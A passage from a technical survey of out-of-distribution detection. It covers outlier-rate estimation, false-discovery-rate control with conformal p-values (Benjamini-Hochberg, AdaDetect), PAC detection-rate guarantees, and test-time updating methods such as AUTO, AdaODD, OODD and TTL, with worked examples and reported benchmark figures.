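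In tests with 400 to 3,200 samples, the method matched or beat its competitors on five of six standard datasets. But judging by the class proportions, no mixture had an outlier rate below about 0.13. The default search also stops at π = 0.1, so the estimate would be about 0.1 even if the true rate were 0.01. A developer who expects few outliers has to extend the search range, and the experiments do not show how accurate the estimate would then be. Storey's estimator has no such floor and is easier to check, but it needs a good score.

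### Limiting the share of wrong flags in a batch

Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 20 outliers and the developer flags every p-value below 0.05. About 49 of the 980 ID inputs will fall below the cut-off, so even if the detector catches all 20 outliers, about 70% of its flags will be wrong. A cut-off of 0.002 would reduce the false alarms to about two, but it would be needlessly strict for a batch with 300 outliers.

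The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adapts the cut-off to the batch. For m test inputs and a target FDR of α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

At a cut-off t, at most about mt of the flagged inputs should be ID. If there are k flags, the estimated share of wrong ones is mt/k, and the procedure picks the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below α. Here are two batches of ten inputs with α = 0.1:

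| Rank k | Limit αk/m | p-values, batch A | p-values, batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.330 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.210 | 0.450 |
| 7–10 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.380 or more | 0.580 or more |

In batch A, the fifth p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the procedure flags the first five inputs. These include the fourth, even though its p-value is just over its limit. In batch B, only the first p-value is within its limit. The procedure therefore flags an input with a p-value of 0.048 in batch A but not in batch B, because batch A contains more evidence of outliers.

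The standard proof of the procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all use the same reserve. If the reserve contains few high scores by chance, every test input gets a p-value that is too small. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the problem's main difficulty. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values tend to rise and fall together, and that under this form of dependence the procedure still keeps the FDR at or below (1 − π)α.

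The dependence makes some methods unreliable. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a batch three times the size of a large reserve, it raises a false alarm for 20.5% of batches without outliers. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for the test.

When π is high, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary. At π = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it holds the FDR to 5% when 10% is allowed. Dividing α by Storey's estimate of the ID share closes most of this gap, and Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR below α for conformal p-values. At π = 0.02, the correction changes α by only about 2%, so it is hardly worth making.

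### How large the reserve must be

With n reserve inputs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), and this can prevent the procedure from flagging anything. Suppose every outlier in the batch with 20 outliers scores above every reserve input. With a reserve of 999, the outliers all get p-values of 0.001. That is within the limit of 0.002 for rank 20, so the procedure flags them all. With a reserve of 400, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0025, which is within the limit only if at least 25 inputs share it. The procedure will then probably flag nothing.

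*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) gives the required size as about m/(αM), where M is the number of flags the developer can count on. This is 500 for the example with 20 outliers. If the developer can't count on any particular number of flags, the required size is m/α, or 10,000.

A small reserve also makes the actual false-alarm rate unpredictable. Conformal p-values keep this rate at or below the cut-off on average over all the reserves a developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. With a cut-off of 0.1 and 100 reserve inputs, Bates and colleagues find a substantial chance that the rate exceeds 0.15. With 1,600 inputs and the same cut-off, the rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.12, but with a cut-off of 0.01 it could still easily exceed 0.015.

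For developers who need more assurance, Bates and colleagues increase the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of reserves, such as 90%. With 1,000 reserve inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. The correction reduces detections most when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs very small p-values. In the example with 20 outliers, it would prevent any detection unless the developer used a larger reserve.

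### AdaDetect: learning the score from the same batch

The procedures above are valid for any score that the developer fixes in advance, but such a score does not use the outliers in the batch. Training a classifier to separate ID inputs from test inputs, as in the reduction of Scott and Blanchard, and using its output as the score would use them, but can make the p-values invalid. A flexible classifier may memorise which inputs came from the test set and give all of them high scores, including the ID ones. If the reserve was part of its ID training data, every test input will then score higher than the reserve and get the smallest possible p-value, so the procedure will flag the entire batch.

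The problem remains even if the developer keeps the reserve out of training altogether, because the classifier can still memorise ID test inputs as members of the test set but cannot memorise reserve inputs.

AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, avoids this by hiding the reserve among the test inputs:

1. Split the known ID inputs into a training part and a reserve.
2. Combine the reserve with the test inputs into one unlabelled pool, without marking which is which.
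3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training part from the pool, and use the predicted probability of belonging to the pool as the score.
4. Compute a conformal p-value for each test input by comparing its score with those of the reserve inputs.
5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

The classifier may still memorise the pool, but this inflates the scores of reserve inputs and ID test inputs alike, which keeps the comparison in step 4 fair. Only the outliers in the pool differ systematically from the training part, so a good classifier gives them the highest scores.

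#### Why the false discovery rate stays under control

The proof depends on permutation invariance, which means that reordering the pool doesn't change the scoring function. If a reserve leaf and a test leaf swap places, the pool still contains the same images, so the classifier is the same and the two leaves exchange scores. If the reserve and the ID test inputs come from the same distribution, the swapped arrangement was also just as likely to occur. An ID test input is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the reserve scores, even though it helped to train the classifier.

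From this, Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values have the same harmless form of dependence as ordinary conformal p-values, and that the FDR is at most (1 − π)α. The result holds for finite samples, any classifier and any kind of outlier, provided the reserve and the ID test inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this requirement (see "When ordinary inputs change too" for the consequences).

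Small departures from permutation invariance can void the guarantee. Subtracting the mean of the reserve from every input before scoring is enough, because that step treats reserve inputs differently from test inputs. So is choosing the number of training rounds by looking at reserve scores alone. Trying several random splits and reporting the one with the most flags also invalidates the result. Marandon and colleagues point to a later method that combines many splits through e-values, a type of evidence that can be averaged. ("How wrong updates accumulate, and how to limit them" uses e-values for a different purpose.)

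The same principle gives a valid threshold for the methods in the two previous sections, as long as the reserve inputs go through every step that the test inputs go through. For RTL, the developer would fit the regression to the reserve and the test inputs together. For WOODS or SAL, the developer would add the reserve to the unlabelled mixture and keep it out of the labelled data.

Marandon and colleagues also show how to choose between classifiers without breaking the rule. They set aside some of the training part to act as the reserve and treat the whole pool as test data. In the real run, they use the classifier that flagged the most points in this trial. The guarantee still holds because the choice depends on the pool only as a whole.

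#### How much it gains

The main experiments used 4,000 ID inputs for training, 1,000 in the reserve, and test batches of 1,000 inputs with π = 0.1. The target FDR was 10%. The table shows the average share of outliers detected over 100 runs by an isolation forest, which learns its score from ID data alone, and by three AdaDetect classifiers.

| Dataset | Isolation forest, ID only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
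|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Network intrusion (KDDCup99) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Mammography | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Musk | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The gains are large, and the average FDR never exceeded 10%. On the digits, with images of 4 as ID and 9 as outliers, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) raised the detection rate to 0.93. A detector that used the same type of network but only ID data reached 0.03, so most of the gain came from learning from the test batch rather than from a better architecture.

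AdaDetect guarantees a limit on wrong flags, but not better detection. On the network intrusion data, the neural network version found slightly fewer outliers than the isolation forest. Another version, which modelled the densities with a fixed formula, had an FDR of 1% on the Shuttle data but found only 2% of the outliers, compared with 45% for the isolation forest. A poor classifier makes AdaDetect flag few inputs, so a low FDR does not show whether the update helped.

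A loss in detection is more likely when outliers are rare. Adding the reserve to the pool reduces their share further. With 1,000 test inputs, a reserve of 1,000 and π = 0.1, outliers make up only 5% of the pool. The bound on the loss contains the reciprocal of this share, much like the factor 1/π in Blanchard and colleagues' analysis. Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that a simple ID-only score may be better when outliers are very sparse. They suggest including one among the candidates in the rehearsal, which seems a sensible default because it takes little extra work and preserves the guarantee.

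### Contaminated reserves and inputs that arrive in sequence

All of these guarantees assume that the reserve contains only ID inputs. If it also contains a few outliers, the detector usually flags too few inputs. Suppose the reserve of 999 contains ten flowers that score as high as the 20 flowers in the test batch. A typical test flower now ranks below about five reserve flowers, so its p-value is about 0.006 instead of 0.001. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at α = 0.1 needs p-values of about 0.002 or less to flag 20 inputs, so it will almost certainly flag none. False alarms don't increase, but the output looks the same as it would for a batch without outliers.

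Cleaning the reserve by deleting its highest scores can be worse. If the developer removes the highest-scoring 2% of genuine leaves as suspected outliers, about 20 of the 980 leaves in the next batch will score higher than everything left in the reserve. These leaves get the smallest possible p-value, as do the 20 flowers, so the procedure flags both groups. About half of its flags are then wrong, compared with a target of 10%. A developer who suspects contamination should have someone inspect the high-scoring reserve inputs and remove only the confirmed outliers.

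The batch procedure also can't decide until every input has arrived. Methods for online FDR control give each input its own cut-off on arrival, drawn from a limited budget that each flag partly replenishes. Marandon and colleagues note that some of these methods suit p-values that depend on each other as AdaDetect's do, but they leave an online version to later work. AdaDetect's scores depend on the entire pool, so a new input could change the scores of inputs the detector had already judged.

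Online procedures also need a larger reserve. Suppose the cut-off for the t-th input is 0.061/t², so that the cut-offs add up to 0.1. With a reserve of 999, the cut-off falls below the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, at the eighth input. If no flag has replenished the budget by then, the detector can never flag anything after that. Cut-offs that shrink more slowly postpone this, but any series of cut-offs with a finite sum eventually falls below 0.001. When outliers are rare, collecting inputs into short batches is often more practical.

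### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Some applications need a limit on missed outliers instead of wrong flags. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists want to flag at least 95% of the specimens from species missing from the classifier's training data, and may have a reasonable idea of how common such specimens are.

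Let F_in(τ), F_out(τ) and F_test(τ) be the shares of ID inputs, outliers and test inputs that score at or below a threshold τ. Rearranging the mixture equation gives the miss rate:

F_out(τ) = (F_test(τ) − (1 − π)F_in(τ)) / π

The developer can estimate every term on the right except π from the two samples. The method picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most q, for example 5%, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

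Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual miss rate is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

½ · log(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. For q, ε and δ all equal to 0.05, this guarantees a detection rate of 90% with about 315,000 inputs per sample at π = 0.1, and about 35 million at π = 0.01. In practice the method needs fewer. On synthetic data with 10,000 inputs per sample and a target of 98%, average detection was 97.5% at π = 0.1 and 93.2% at π = 0.01.

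The guarantee also holds if the developer uses an upper bound in place of π, provided that, at every threshold, the score flags at least as large a share of outliers as of ID inputs. But a looser bound makes the detector flag more ID inputs. The table shows the results for the earlier example with unlimited data and a target miss rate of 5%. In that example, ID inputs follow N(0, 1), outliers lie around 2 and the true π is 0.1.

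| Assumed π | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.63 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 1.18 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.105 | 0.87 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.11 | 0.13 | 45% | below 0.1% |
| 0.20 | −1.28 | 90% | below 0.1% |

Overstating π by one percentage point, as 0.11 instead of 0.10, nearly quadruples the false-alarm rate. About 9% of the supposed outliers are then really ID inputs. The method may miss only 5% of the supposed outliers, so it has to flag nearly half of all ID inputs. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. When they overstated π by between 0.002 and 0.01, detection rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

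Understating π breaks the guarantee. When 10% of the outliers have p-values above 0.5, Storey's estimator gives an average of 0.08, the value in the first row, which leads to a miss rate of 23%. Both Storey's estimator and kernel mean estimation estimate π_min, the lowest rate that fits the data, but this method needs an upper bound on π. Liu and colleagues had not found a method that guarantees one, and the impossibility result of Blanchard and colleagues shows that unlabelled data alone cannot provide a useful one in general.

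The bound therefore has to come from outside knowledge or from labels. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs and finds 100 outliers. The 95% upper confidence bound on π is then about 0.117. Using this bound in the example would still flag about 65% of ID inputs. The developer would do better to set the threshold directly from the scores of the 100 labelled outliers.

Even with a good bound, the guarantee covers only later outliers that come from the same distribution as those in the sample. The guarantee still holds if the outlier rate changes, because the threshold depends only on how the outliers score. Liu and colleagues rule out adversarial settings because an adversary can choose outliers that score below any fixed threshold.

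## Updating the detector during testing

Unlike a detector trained on a stored mixture, an online detector keeps updating as inputs arrive, so it can respond to a kind of outlier that first appears long after deployment.

### The common loop

Most online methods repeat the same steps:

1. Score the new input with the current detector.
2. Give a verdict.
3. If the score is clearly high or clearly low, pseudo-label the input as an outlier or as ID. Ignore the cases in between.
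4. Use the pseudo-labelled inputs to change the network's weights or to add to a store of examples.
5. Continue with the next input.

Some methods swap steps 2 and 4 and learn from a small batch before scoring it, which delays the verdicts.

Pseudo-outliers, like flags, are less often correct when outliers are rare. If step 3 selects 60% of outliers and 10% of ID inputs, 86% of the pseudo-outliers are real outliers at π = 0.5, but only 6% are at π = 0.01.

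### Changing the weights: AUTO

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, update the network after single inputs. Their method selects inputs by confidence, the highest softmax probability. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the confidence on training images, it computes two margins:

m_in = μ + k₁σ and m_out = μ − k₂σ

Inputs with a confidence above m_in become pseudo-ID inputs, and those below m_out become pseudo-outliers. For convolutional networks, k₁ is 0 and k₂ is 3. On CIFAR-100, μ was 0.9977 and σ was 0.0111, so m_out started at 0.964. Many ordinary test images probably fall below this threshold, because the classifier's confidence is close to 1 on its training images but it misclassifies more than a fifth of new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some ID inputs become pseudo-outliers early in the stream.

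The upper margin stays fixed, but the lower one moves. After M pseudo-outliers, a new input with a confidence c below m_out changes the margin to

m_out ← (M · m_out + c)/(M + 1)

With M = 9, m_out = 0.964 and c = 0.5, the new margin is 0.918. Only inputs with confidence below the margin change it, so the margin can only fall. Training on outliers lowers the network's confidence on all inputs, so with a fixed margin, more and more ID inputs would become pseudo-outliers. Lowering the margin compensates for this. The starting value seems to matter little. When Yang and colleagues estimated μ and σ from 100 training images, m_out started at 0.991, yet FPR95 on Places365 was 47.0%, compared with 46.3% when they used all 50,000.

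Each pseudo-outlier triggers two training steps, which reduce the sum of three losses:

- The outlier loss is the penalty from Outlier Exposure, applied to the pseudo-outlier.
- The ID loss is the usual classification loss on a memory that holds one image per class. The memory starts with training images, and each pseudo-ID input replaces the image of its predicted class.
- The consistency loss compares the updated network with a frozen copy of the original. It is zero if both predict the same class for the pseudo-outlier. Otherwise it equals the updated network's probability for its new class, minus its probability for the original class, plus 0.2. This loss has a weight of 0.1, and the other two have a weight of 1.

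The consistency loss mainly protects ID images that the filter has wrongly selected. Suppose the original network classified a leaf as scab, and the updated one assigns probabilities of 0.5 to healthy and 0.3 to scab. The loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, and reducing it moves the prediction back towards scab.

The memory matters much more than the consistency loss. On CIFAR-100, training on pseudo-outliers alone reduced FPR95 from 83.5% to 60.3%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 65.9%. Without ID examples, the network can reduce the outlier loss by becoming less confident about everything, which does little to separate outliers from ID inputs. With the memory, FPR95 was 12.5% and accuracy was 77.6%. Adding the consistency loss improved these figures only slightly, to 11.9% and 77.9%.

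AUTO also limits the damage by updating only the last feature block, the final group of layers before the classifier's output layer. Updating all the weights gave an FPR95 of 35.5% and an accuracy of 64.6%. It took 11.2 times as long as plain classification, compared with 3.4 times for updating the last block. Updating only the output layer had almost no effect on detection, with an FPR95 of 80.0%.

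The table shows the average FPR95 (%) over six outlier sets for two networks, ResNet-34 and WideResNet.

| Detector | Source of outliers | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 46.49 | 52.00 | 83.53 | 79.15 |
| Outlier Exposure | auxiliary images | 6.02 | 7.08 | 58.52 | 54.04 |
| Energy fine-tuning | auxiliary images | 2.93 | 2.91 | 53.02 | 44.43 |
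| WOODS | stored mixture | 10.10 | 12.14 | 34.90 | 22.65 |
| AUTO | test stream | 6.47 | 9.45 | 11.85 | 17.55 |

AUTO did best on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 both methods that train on auxiliary images missed fewer outliers. AUTO's FPR95 was 11.85% with energy as the final score and 13.29% with softmax, so the choice of score explains very little of the gain.

The effect on classification accuracy varied. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.51% to 77.90% with ResNet but fell from 75.84% to 73.71% with WideResNet. On ImageNet, AUTO reduced the FPR95 of a ResNet-50 to 13.5%, compared with 28.6% for the best fixed detector, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.4%. Yang and colleagues call such losses acceptable, though that depends on the application. When diagnosing disease from leaves, a loss of two or three points would mean 20 to 30 more wrong diagnoses per thousand leaves.

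Ordinary test-time adaptation did worse. On CIFAR-100 streams with outliers, Tent lowered AUROC from 74.3% to 68.3% and accuracy from 77.5% to 67.0%. This fits the earlier argument that lowering entropy makes outliers harder to detect.

#### AUTO compared with WOODS

AUTO's lead over WOODS on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret. Katz-Samuels and colleagues got 11.53% with WOODS on a similar collection of outliers, using a mixture that contained only 10% outliers. Yang and colleagues trained WOODS on mixtures with about 50% outliers and got 22.65% or 34.90%, depending on the network. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the gap.

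AUTO has a clearer advantage when the outliers change. In one test, a CIFAR-100 network received scene photographs from LSUN and then from Places365. The FPR95 of WOODS rose from 24.3% on LSUN to 75.9% on Places365, while that of AUTO rose from 0.7% to 51.8%.

A developer can also use both methods, first retraining on a stored mixture with WOODS and then updating during testing with AUTO. On Places365, WOODS alone had an FPR95 of 62.5% and AUTO alone 52.4%. Starting AUTO from the WOODS network reduced the FPR95 to 47.0%, although accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.2%.

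#### How the outlier rate affects AUTO

Half of the inputs in the main CIFAR tests were outliers. Yang and colleagues also varied this share for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34:

| π | FPR95 on textures (%) | FPR95 on Places365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.6 | 81.5 |
| 0.1 | 44.9 | 77.8 |
| 0.3 | 23.1 | 52.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.5 | 46.3 |
| 0.9 | 23.5 | 42.1 |

At π = 0.1, most of the benefit on Places365 disappears. Another comparison in the paper reports an average of 13.1% over all six outlier sets at what appears to be the same rate, but the two values in the table would put that average above 20% even if the other four were zero. That comparison may state the rate as the share of outliers, while the paper normally states it as the share of ID inputs.

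The absolute number of outliers may matter as much as their share. Judging by the dataset sizes, π in the ImageNet tests was about 0.17 for three of the outlier sets and 0.10 for textures, yet AUTO reached an FPR95 of 19.1% on textures. That stream contained 5,640 outliers, whereas a CIFAR stream with 10,000 ID images and π = 0.1 contains about 1,100.

Detection is harder when the outliers are varied. AUTO had an FPR95 of 42.2% when Places365 and house numbers arrived in the same stream, compared with an average of roughly 25% when they arrived in separate streams.

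### Storing examples: AdaODD

AdaODD adds feature vectors to the store that its nearest-neighbour score uses, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits OOD detection better than training does, because outliers are usually scarce and training on so few examples gives unstable gradients. Classification accuracy cannot fall, since the classifier doesn't change.

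Let z be the feature vector of a test input x, scaled to length one, and let z_i be its k nearest neighbours in the store. The score is

s(x) = (1/k) Σ w_i ‖z − z_i‖

The store begins with the training features, each with weight w_i = 1. The threshold τ accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. After giving its verdict, AdaODD decides whether to store the input, using a selection margin γ of at least 1:

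- If s(x) > γτ, it stores z as an outlier, with a weight called the outlier scale.
- If s(x) < τ/γ, it stores z as an ID example, with weight 1.
- Otherwise it stores nothing.

With τ = 1 and γ = 1.2, for example, AdaODD would ignore inputs that score between 0.83 and 1.2.

Under the basic idea, adding an outlier to the store makes similar outliers look less unusual, and the outlier scale corrects this flaw. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an outlier at (2, 2), training examples at (0, 0) and (1, 1), k = 1 and τ = 1. The weights of 2 and 3 in the table are additions to their example.

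| Store | Nearest example | Distance | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | flagged |
| Plus an outlier with weight 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | accepted |
| Plus an outlier with weight 2 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | 1.41 | flagged |
| Plus an outlier with weight 3 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | 2.12 | flagged |

In this example, any scale above 1.41 keeps the outlier above the threshold. But no finite scale works in every case, because the distance shrinks as the new outlier gets closer to the stored one. An outlier at (2.49, 2.49) is only 0.014 from the stored example, so the scale would have to exceed 70. Using more neighbours helps if some are distant training examples, but less once the store contains many similar flowers. An infinite scale would flag every input that has a stored outlier among its neighbours, including any leaves near a stored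 flower.

Zhang and colleagues report that AdaODD reduces FPR95 by 23.23% on CIFAR-10 and by 38% on ImageNet compared with advanced existing methods. A large gain is plausible if many outliers are moderately similar to each other, so that a stored outlier is close enough to a new one to be among its nearest neighbours but far enough away for the scale to work. Because AdaODD scores each input before storing it, the gain must come from earlier inputs. Errors can also carry over, since a flower stored with weight 1 makes later flowers look normal, and they can build up until the memory is useless ("How wrong updates accumulate, and how to limit them").

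### A separate store for outliers: OODD

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, keep ID examples and suspected outliers in separate stores, which they call dictionaries. Their score subtracts an input's similarity to the first from its similarity to the second:

s(x) = cos(z, 5th most similar outlier example) − cos(z, K-th most similar ID example)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. K is between 5 and 100, depending on the dataset. A close match to a stored outlier now raises the score, so OODD needs no outlier scale.

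Suppose a flower has a similarity of 0.6 to the ID store and a leaf has 0.7. The ID term alone gives them close scores of −0.6 and −0.7. If the outlier store contains enough flowers, the flower might have a similarity of 0.9 to it and the leaf 0.5. The scores are then 0.3 and −0.2.

The ID store contains features of cropped training images that the classifier recognises with high confidence, and it never changes. The outlier store is a fixed-length priority queue, with 512 entries for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet. It keeps the most outlier-like inputs so far, as measured by the ID term alone. When a more extreme input arrives, it replaces the least extreme one in the queue. The queue starts partly filled with a few low-confidence crops of training images, which reduces early fluctuations.

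The ID term never changes, so earlier mistakes don't affect which inputs enter the queue later. This removes one source of feedback that AUTO and AdaODD both have. But the rule compares inputs only with one another and has no minimum score, so the queue will fill with ID inputs if there are too few outliers.

Yang and colleagues tested OODD on near outliers, which resemble the ID classes, and on far outliers, which differ more clearly. The table compares OODD's FPR95 (%) with that of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector.

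| ID data | Near, fixed | Near, OODD | Far, fixed | Far, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 60.2 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | 70.9 | 71.4 | 34.1 | 27.6 |

The gains are consistent on far outliers but much smaller on near outliers, where FPR95 rose slightly on two of the four datasets. This is presumably because the fixed ID term ranks too few near outliers among the most extreme inputs. In the same tests, RTL++ had an FPR95 of 67.1% on far outliers for CIFAR-100, compared with 56.6% for plain energy. This is much worse than Fan and colleagues reported, possibly because the batches of 512 inputs were no larger than the number of features in the network.

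#### When the outliers change

The queue never discards an extreme example because of its age, so it may have little room for outliers that come later in the stream. Yang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 detector on textures, Places365 scenes and house numbers in three different orders. The table lists their FPR95 figures (%) by each set's position in the stream.

| Outlier set | Without the outlier store | First | Second | Third |
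|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.6 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| Places365 | 60.7 | 50.6 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| House numbers | 51.8 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 18.7 |

OODD improved detection in every case, but by less when a dataset came later in testing. Places365 gained only two percentage points when it came third. Its photographs are probably not extreme enough to replace the textures and house numbers already stored. A developer who expects new kinds of outliers could delete stored examples after a fixed time, although the detector might then lack examples of an older kind that returns.

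One test included 100 outliers among 10,000 ID images from ImageNet-200, so real outliers could fill at most 100 of the queue's usual 2,048 places, less than 5%. Yang and colleagues used this test to compare ways of initially filling the queue and found that all of them soon performed similarly. They did not compare these results with the same detector without an outlier store, so the test does not show that OODD helps at this outlier rate (π = 0.01).

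OODD adds each batch of 512 inputs to the queue before scoring it, so an input can match its own stored copy. Using the fifth most similar example limits this effect, because at least four other stored examples must be similar too. Some of the benefit still comes from inputs in the same batch. An application that needs an immediate result could not use the method in this form.

### Vision-language models: AdaNeg and TTL

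Vision-language models such as CLIP map images and text into the same feature space. They can classify a photograph by measuring its similarity to descriptions such as "a photo of a leaf with scab". A standard outlier score for CLIP, MCM, is the softmax score computed from these similarities.

Text can also describe outliers. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares each image with the ID classes and with many negative labels from text databases. For the orchard, the negative labels might include "tulip" and "tractor". But a fixed list may contain nothing close to the outliers that appear during testing.

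*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) builds negative proxies, which are reference points for outliers, from the test images. It uses negative labels to choose which image features to store, and the stored features represent the outliers more accurately than the labels alone. On ImageNet, AdaNeg raised AUROC by 2.45 percentage points and lowered FPR95 by 6.48 points compared with existing methods.

Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, learn the text instead and need no external labels. TTL creates one outlier prompt for each ID class, which initially reads the same as the class's own description. Only the words before the class name can change, and they do so as continuous vectors, so the result need not correspond to real words. Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen. The method works as follows:

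1. Score each image with a base detector, usually MCM, and split the scores into two groups at the threshold that minimises the sum of the variances within the groups. Images in the more outlier-like group become pseudo-outliers.
2. After every 64 images, adjust the outlier prompts so that pseudo-outliers match them better than they match the class descriptions, and the other images match them less. Both groups have the same total weight, whatever their sizes.
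3. Split the pseudo-outliers again by how well they match the outlier prompts. Strengthen the match for the upper group and weaken it for the lower group, which is likely to contain more misclassified ID images. Ye and colleagues call this purification.
4. Add the text features of the prompts to a bank of 2,048, and keep those least similar to any ID class.
5. Compute the final score s(x) = s_base(x) + β · max cos(z, t), where the maximum is over all text features t in the bank and β is a small weight.

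Step 1 requires no estimate of π, but it always produces two groups. If there are no outliers and the scores follow a normal distribution, the best threshold is the mean, so half of the ID images become pseudo-outliers. Purification can remove some of these errors, but it cannot identify all the pseudo-outliers as ID.

Ye and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP, with these average FPR95 figures (%):

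| Method | What changes during testing | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | 42.8 | 73.1 |
| OODD | stored image features | 23.6 | 74.2 |
| AdaNeg | stored image features, guided by negative labels | 19.2 | 40.5 |
| TTL | outlier prompts and stored text features | 12.5 | 2.4 |

The ImageNet result for OODD is close to the 24.8% average implied by its own paper, so this baseline seems fair. Purification and the bank both contribute to TTL's lead. On ImageNet, FPR95 rose to 18.4% without purification and to 24.6% without the bank. Adding an image store like OODD's to TTL reduced FPR95 to 9.2%, so images and text provide partly different information.

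#### Dependence on the base detector

TTL tends to reinforce its base detector's decisions, whether right or wrong. The supplement to *TTL* reports results for several base detectors, including FA, which learns its prompts from labelled ID images, and two weaker variants of MCM. The standard tests in this table use the same four outlier sets as the ImageNet results above.

| Test | Base detector | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
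|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | FA | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | MCM | 90.8 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | MaxLogit | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet, near outliers | FA | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | MCM-Var | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100, near outliers | MCM | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet, near outliers | MCM | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | MCM-Entropy | 68.6 | 58.6 |

All three base detectors with an AUROC above 80% improved by at least five percentage points. Around 70%, results ranged from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 13, so AUROC alone does not predict whether the update will help. Ye and colleagues say the update failed on near outliers because MCM could not separate them from ID images even before the update. A better base detector solved the problem in their test, but a developer without labelled outliers may not know which row of the table applies.

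Several newer methods also use test images to improve the text. *Activation Matters* selects negative labels that respond strongly to likely outliers, and *ANTS* has a multimodal language model describe stored images that look like outliers. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates text and image proxies together and reports an FPR95 on ImageNet 45.98% lower than strong negative-label baselines. All three methods still need to identify likely outliers before they can learn from them.

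### The conditions behind the gains

The test conditions differed, so the results do not give a reliable ranking of the methods.

| Condition | AUTO | OODD | TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier rate π | 0.5 on CIFAR, about 0.1–0.17 on ImageNet | not stated for the main tests, 0.01 in one test | not stated |
| Stream | usually one outlier set, with tests of two sets mixed or in sequence | usually one outlier set, with a test of three in sequence | one outlier set, in three random orders |
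| Inputs per update | 1 | 512 | 64 |
| Data for tuning | labelled outliers from a different set | labelled outliers from a source that also appears in the tests, but different images | β chosen separately for each ID dataset, with no separate outlier set described |
| Scored before learning? | yes | no | yes, except for the last input in each batch |

Large gains are plausible under these conditions. A typical stream contains thousands of images from a single outlier set, so the detector needs to learn only one additional category, such as house numbers. Because the order is random, outliers also appear early and regularly. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet stream in three ways, AUROC ranged only from 97.2% to 97.34%. This suggests that random variation in order has little effect, but it provides little evidence about bursts of outliers after long periods without any.

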